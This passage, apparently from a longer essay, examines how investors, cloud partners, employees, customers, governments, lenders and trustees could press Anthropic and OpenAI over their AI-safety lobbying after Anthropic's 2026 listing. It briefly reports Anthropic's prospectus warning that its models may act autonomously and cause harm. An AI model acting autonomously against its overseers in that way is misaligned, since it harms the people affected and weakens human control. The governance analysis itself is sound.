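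### What a listing adds

There are good reasons to think that private ownership blocks the remedies investors used on climate. A private company doesn't publish a proxy statement or hold public shareholder votes, and it can keep most of its finances and legal risks confidential. OpenAI's investors put in $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and most will earn a good return only if the company keeps growing fast.

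Anthropic's listing shows how much disclosure a private company can avoid. Its prospectus has about 94 pages of risk factors, including a warning that damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. SEC staff also seem to have made Anthropic describe its business more carefully. Legal 500 reports that the company replaced an annualised estimate of revenue per employee with a figure based on past results, and believes the staff's comments prompted such edits.

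However, a prospectus covers what might cost investors money, not what the company asks governments for. The company may also tone down its warnings there. The commentator thezvi complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and what Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. Anthropic did tell investors that its models may act autonomously and cause harm, but anyone scoring the company's consistency should still compare its prospectus with what its executives tell the public.

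A listing also brings in shareholders who are unlikely to sell. By the end of 2026, funds that track stock indices may buy up to 30% of the shares Anthropic offered, according to an estimate in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). These funds have to hold the stock while it remains in the index, so they can't threaten to sell. Since they can't win a vote at Anthropic either, they can do little except talk to the company.

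### A few large partners

The best reply to the case against private ownership is that one large investor can demand more than hundreds of small ones. A shareholder in a listed company can ask for a report in an advisory vote, but an investor in a private funding round can withhold its money until the company promises the report in a contract. OpenAI was seeking investors in autumn 2026 and wanted their commitments before Anthropic listed, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). A company in a hurry may agree to an inexpensive condition, such as an annual account of its lobbying. But an investor that insisted on this would risk losing its place in the round to another that didn't.

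Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* estimates that Anthropic's largest outside owners after the listing are Amazon, with about 14.7%, and Alphabet, with about 13.7%. Amazon's shares carry no votes, and thezvi writes that Google also holds non-voting shares. Their power comes from their other business with Anthropic. Cloud marketplaces run by partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in about 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic has also agreed to spend $111 billion on computing from Google, $110 billion from Amazon and $31 billion from Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. It will probably need more computing, and a supplier could attach conditions to the next contract.

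A cloud company could therefore hurt Anthropic far more than a pension fund could hurt ExxonMobil. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft have little apparent reason to use this power to get stricter AI laws. All three sell competing models, and their lobbyists backed the ban on state AI laws, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it. They could as easily press Anthropic to support weaker regulation. Amazon and Google also each had a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the listing price, so they would lose a lot of money if a safety law slowed its growth.

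### Diversified investors and AI risk

On climate, large funds argued that one company's lobbying could damage the rest of their portfolios. The same reasoning applies to an AI accident. If a model helped criminals shut down banks, the developer would bear only part of the loss, especially if it wasn't insured against it. A fund that held shares in both the developer and the banks would bear much more.

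Suppose a safety law would cost AI companies $100 billion in profits and cut by one percentage point the chance of an accident that would cost other listed companies $20 trillion. The law would save the other companies $200 billion on average, so a fund that owned the whole market should support it. If the law cut the chance by only 0.1 points, it would save them $20 billion, and the fund should oppose it. The fund would break even at a reduction of half a percentage point. These figures are invented, and nobody can yet estimate the real ones well enough to tell whether a given bill would do better than break even.

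The argument is also weaker for AI than for climate because AI developers and their suppliers make up a much larger part of the stock market than oil companies do. A law that slowed AI would therefore directly reduce the value of a diversified fund. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq index fell more than 11% between early October and 19 November 2026, as investors worried about an AI bubble and how companies were financing AI. The fall shows how much a fund could lose if enthusiasm for AI fades, although it was not about safety.

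On the other hand, AI developers expect severe risks within years, while much of the damage from climate change will come after today's fund managers retire. A manager who believes the developers has a more immediate reason to act on AI than on climate.

Diversified investors have the strongest financial reason to prevent AI accidents that would be very expensive but that most companies would survive. Their financial reason to prevent extinction is weaker, because a fund can't lose more than the value of its portfolio, which is a tiny part of what everyone would lose. Extinction would also leave nobody to compare investments, and thezvi remarks that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

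### Employees and *Pacing the Frontier*

Employees of AI developers have more leverage over their employers than employees of most companies do. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and had earned over $6.6 million in revenue per employee in the previous 12 months. Its rivals would hire many of them immediately. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back as chief executive within days. But they used their leverage to restore an executive and defeat a non-profit board that had the legal right to remove him.

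The staff letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, is a better test of whether employees can change what their companies do about risk. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it quickly, whereas investors in the climate campaigns often needed several years and a lost vote to get a new statement from an oil company.

A company can easily endorse a policy until the policy requires it to give something up. After reading Anthropic's prospectus, thezvi concluded that the company would bring in outside evaluators on its own but would slow development only if the whole industry did. He also thinks the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If he is right, the plan relies on progress that slower development would delay.

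Anthropic's condition may still be sincere. A company that slowed down alone would lose customers to less careful competitors and might not make anyone safer. But a company that will act only with others has a strong reason to lobby for a law that binds them all. The rewritten FRONTIER Act would require developers to disclose their work on AI systems that help build their successors. Disclosure is a much milder requirement than slowing down, so a company that endorsed the letter should find it easy to support. If either company lobbied to remove the disclosure requirement, its staff would have good reason to think the endorsement meant little.

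The listing made thousands of current and former Anthropic staff millionaires on paper, so many employees can now afford to resign over a disagreement. But it also means employees lose money if slower development lowers the share price. Anthropic gives employees other than the founders a separate class of shares with votes on a few matters. According to thezvi, these votes depend almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity, and employees could overrule the Trust together with the founders but not without them.

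### Customers and governments

More than 1,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $1 million in the year to September 2026, and about 250 paid $10 million or more. A large customer could ask about lobbying before it renews a contract, as many already ask suppliers about their emissions. But most businesses probably choose a model based on how well it works. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, which thezvi attributes partly to customers' dislike of some of its models. To switch, a customer would also need to find a developer whose lobbying it preferred, and there are only a few developers.

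The US government has already tried to use its position as a customer to punish an AI developer. In February 2026, after a public clash between Anthropic and the Pentagon, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, Anthropic's model. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and the dispute was before two federal courts in May. In August, the court in California ruled that the supply-chain risk label was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

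The boycott seems to have done Anthropic limited commercial harm, since its revenue in the first half of the year was about 14 times that of a year earlier. The government was using its buying power against a developer that wanted to limit how the military could use its models. A different administration could use that power to promote safety by buying only from developers that accept independent safety tests, but this would last only until the next change of government.

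OpenAI has also discussed selling a stake to the Trump administration, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. A government that owned part of OpenAI could ask for more information than the public gets. But it would profit when the company grew, which might make it a worse regulator.

### Lenders, trustees and compulsory disclosure

AI developers need enormous sums, and lenders can write conditions into a loan. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly seven times the $131.8 billion it held in cash and short-term investments in September 2026. Only about $70 billion falls due within 12 months, so it does not need to accept difficult terms yet. Amodei has said he would like Anthropic to borrow once it has an investment-grade credit rating, and its bonds are now rated one notch below that. A lender might insist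 on precautions against an uninsurable accident, because such an accident could stop the company from repaying. The lender has less reason to care about the borrower's lobbying, and might prefer a weak law that lets the borrower earn money sooner.

Anthropic's trustees are the people best placed to ask for a lobbying review at the company. They cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but they choose most of the directors who can. The trustees could tell those directors that they expect a yearly comparison of the company's warnings with its lobbying, and replace any who refused. The OpenAI Foundation could do the same at OpenAI. An outsider would probably achieve more by writing to either body than by filing a resolution. But neither has to reply, and thezvi thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance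 than for AI safety.

A law requiring companies to disclose the positions they lobby for would not depend on the goodwill of founders or trustees. It could cover OpenAI while it is private and SpaceX regardless of how many votes Musk has. Companies can lobby against such a law, but a frontier developer that says the public should know about AI's dangers would find it awkward to oppose disclosing what it asks legislators to do about them.
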